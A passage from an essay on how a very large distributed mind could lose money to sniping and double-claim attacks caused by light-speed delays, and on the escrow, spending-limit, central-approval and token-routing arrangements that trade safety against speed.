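Preventing sniping requires a much shorter wait than preventing double claims. West can require customers to place binding orders, hold each order for *T*ₘ − *d*/*c*, and then use whatever price has arrived. Any news the adversary could have carried from East will have reached West by then. An Earth-sized mind with fiber links would need to wait about 21 milliseconds, and one with light-speed links wouldn't need to wait at all.

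The parts must communicate to prevent a double claim. Kent estimates that checking with every other part takes about twice the time needed to cross the network, or 85 milliseconds for an Earth-sized mind and 933 for a Jupiter-sized one. Kent considers this too slow for fast local trading on Earth, let alone trading between planets. *Dynamic Probabilistic Reliable Broadcast* (2023) describes a more efficient way to broadcast payments that leaves a small probability of double spending. Whether that probability is acceptable depends on how much money is at risk. With $999 million at risk, a one-in-a-million chance of double spending costs an average of $999 per attempt.

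Wider margins make ordinary customers cover the losses caused by snipers, and a mind with longer delays would have to charge those customers more. Wider margins hardly help against double claims, since no reasonable fee on honest payments would cover a loss of 999 times the purse.

Escrow removes the overdraft, but if $1 million is split into 1,000 equal shares, each part can spend only $1,000 without asking for more. Sandberg's hierarchy suggests a compromise in which each internally synchronized unit could hold one larger share, since its members could agree over short distances. An adversary might still tie up shares by starting deals and never finishing them. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* considers this threat and acknowledges that its protocol may leave part of a budget stranded. The protection also works only if no part can spend money outside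 the protocol.

Kent describes another arrangement, for tokens that the mind itself has issued. Before leaving one office, a holder must name the next office where the token will be valid. The first office sends a confirmation ahead, and the second accepts the token only if that confirmation has arrived. This prevents anyone from making a token valid in two places at once, and no office has to check with all the others. However, the holder has to choose a destination before knowing what they will find there. Kent's S-money relaxes this requirement by letting information from several places determine where a token becomes valid.

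Requiring central approval only for large payments keeps small ones fast. Suppose each of the 1,000 parts may commit a total of up to $5,000 per window without the center's approval. The overdraft is then at most $5 million. The limit has to apply to each part's total because a thief could otherwise split a large claim into small ones. A request from the surface to the center and back takes 42.5 milliseconds in an Earth-sized mind and 466 milliseconds in a Jupiter-sized one. The center also becomes a target. *distributed vs centralized agents* warns that an agent with a leader is vulnerable to anyone who can impersonate or subvert that leader.

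Kent lists several reasons why punishment may not be enough, even though it doesn't burden honest customers and Bezerra and Kuznetsov's system publishes proof of who cheated. The thieves may have consumed the goods or fled with them, each accomplice may claim not to have known about the others, and a saboteur may not mind being caught. A mind that sold information could also never get it back. Sniping is even harder to punish, because the sniper only accepted a price that the mind had offered.

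### How well the recorded cases fit

The best measurements of sniping come from stock exchanges, where the quotes belong to many owners. When one firm snipes another in London, most of the money just moves between them, whereas a mind that owned all the stale quotes would bear the full loss. If its own parts traded with each other at stale prices, the mind would keep the money, so only its dealings with outsiders put it at risk. The exchange data therefore don't show how much a mind would lose, which depends on how much it trades with outsiders and how fast its links are.

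Digital currencies show that accomplices can outrun a network's own messages, but the victim is usually a merchant or a currency exchange rather than the network. Attacks that rewrite the blockchain are even less relevant to a very large mind, because they work only where strangers vote with computing power, and a mind should know which parts belong to it.

A bank is the best match for a very large mind because all its terminals draw on the same money. But distance explained almost none of the 60-second window that the Citibank thieves used, and the kiosks couldn't question why a customer kept requesting the same sum. A mind's parts might be able to, though they might also have to decide within milliseconds.

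No recorded victim combined a single pool of money, intelligent parts, and delays close to the minimum set by the speed of light. The cases are good evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence about how much a very large mind would lose.

### Would a capable mind allow it?

One objection is that a capable mind would never let distant parts commit everything it owns, and for the double claim this is mostly right. Suppose giving all 1,000 parts full authority over the $1 million purse earned an extra $100 an hour from deals that couldn't wait. A full attack could overdraw the purse by $999 million, so the arrangement would make money only if such attacks succeeded less than once in about 1,140 years. With the $5,000 limit and the same extra earnings, the mind would break even with one successful attack about every six years.

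Every safer arrangement makes the mind slower or its parts less independent. A part with a small share must turn down some good deals, and a part that must ask first loses any deal that expires before the answer arrives. If the mind keeps taking authority away from its parts, they become more like the robots in the extreme case of Schwitzgebel and Nelson's example, which only relay what they see while the orbiting computer does all the thinking.

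A mind could also avoid most of the problem by staying small. In *Concentrated Intelligence*, Sandberg (2001) describes an intelligence packed as densely as possible into a single volume to reduce delays. He judges it less flexible than a distributed one but probably more efficient. Such a mind could still send out distant probes and machines, as long as none could spend much without its approval.
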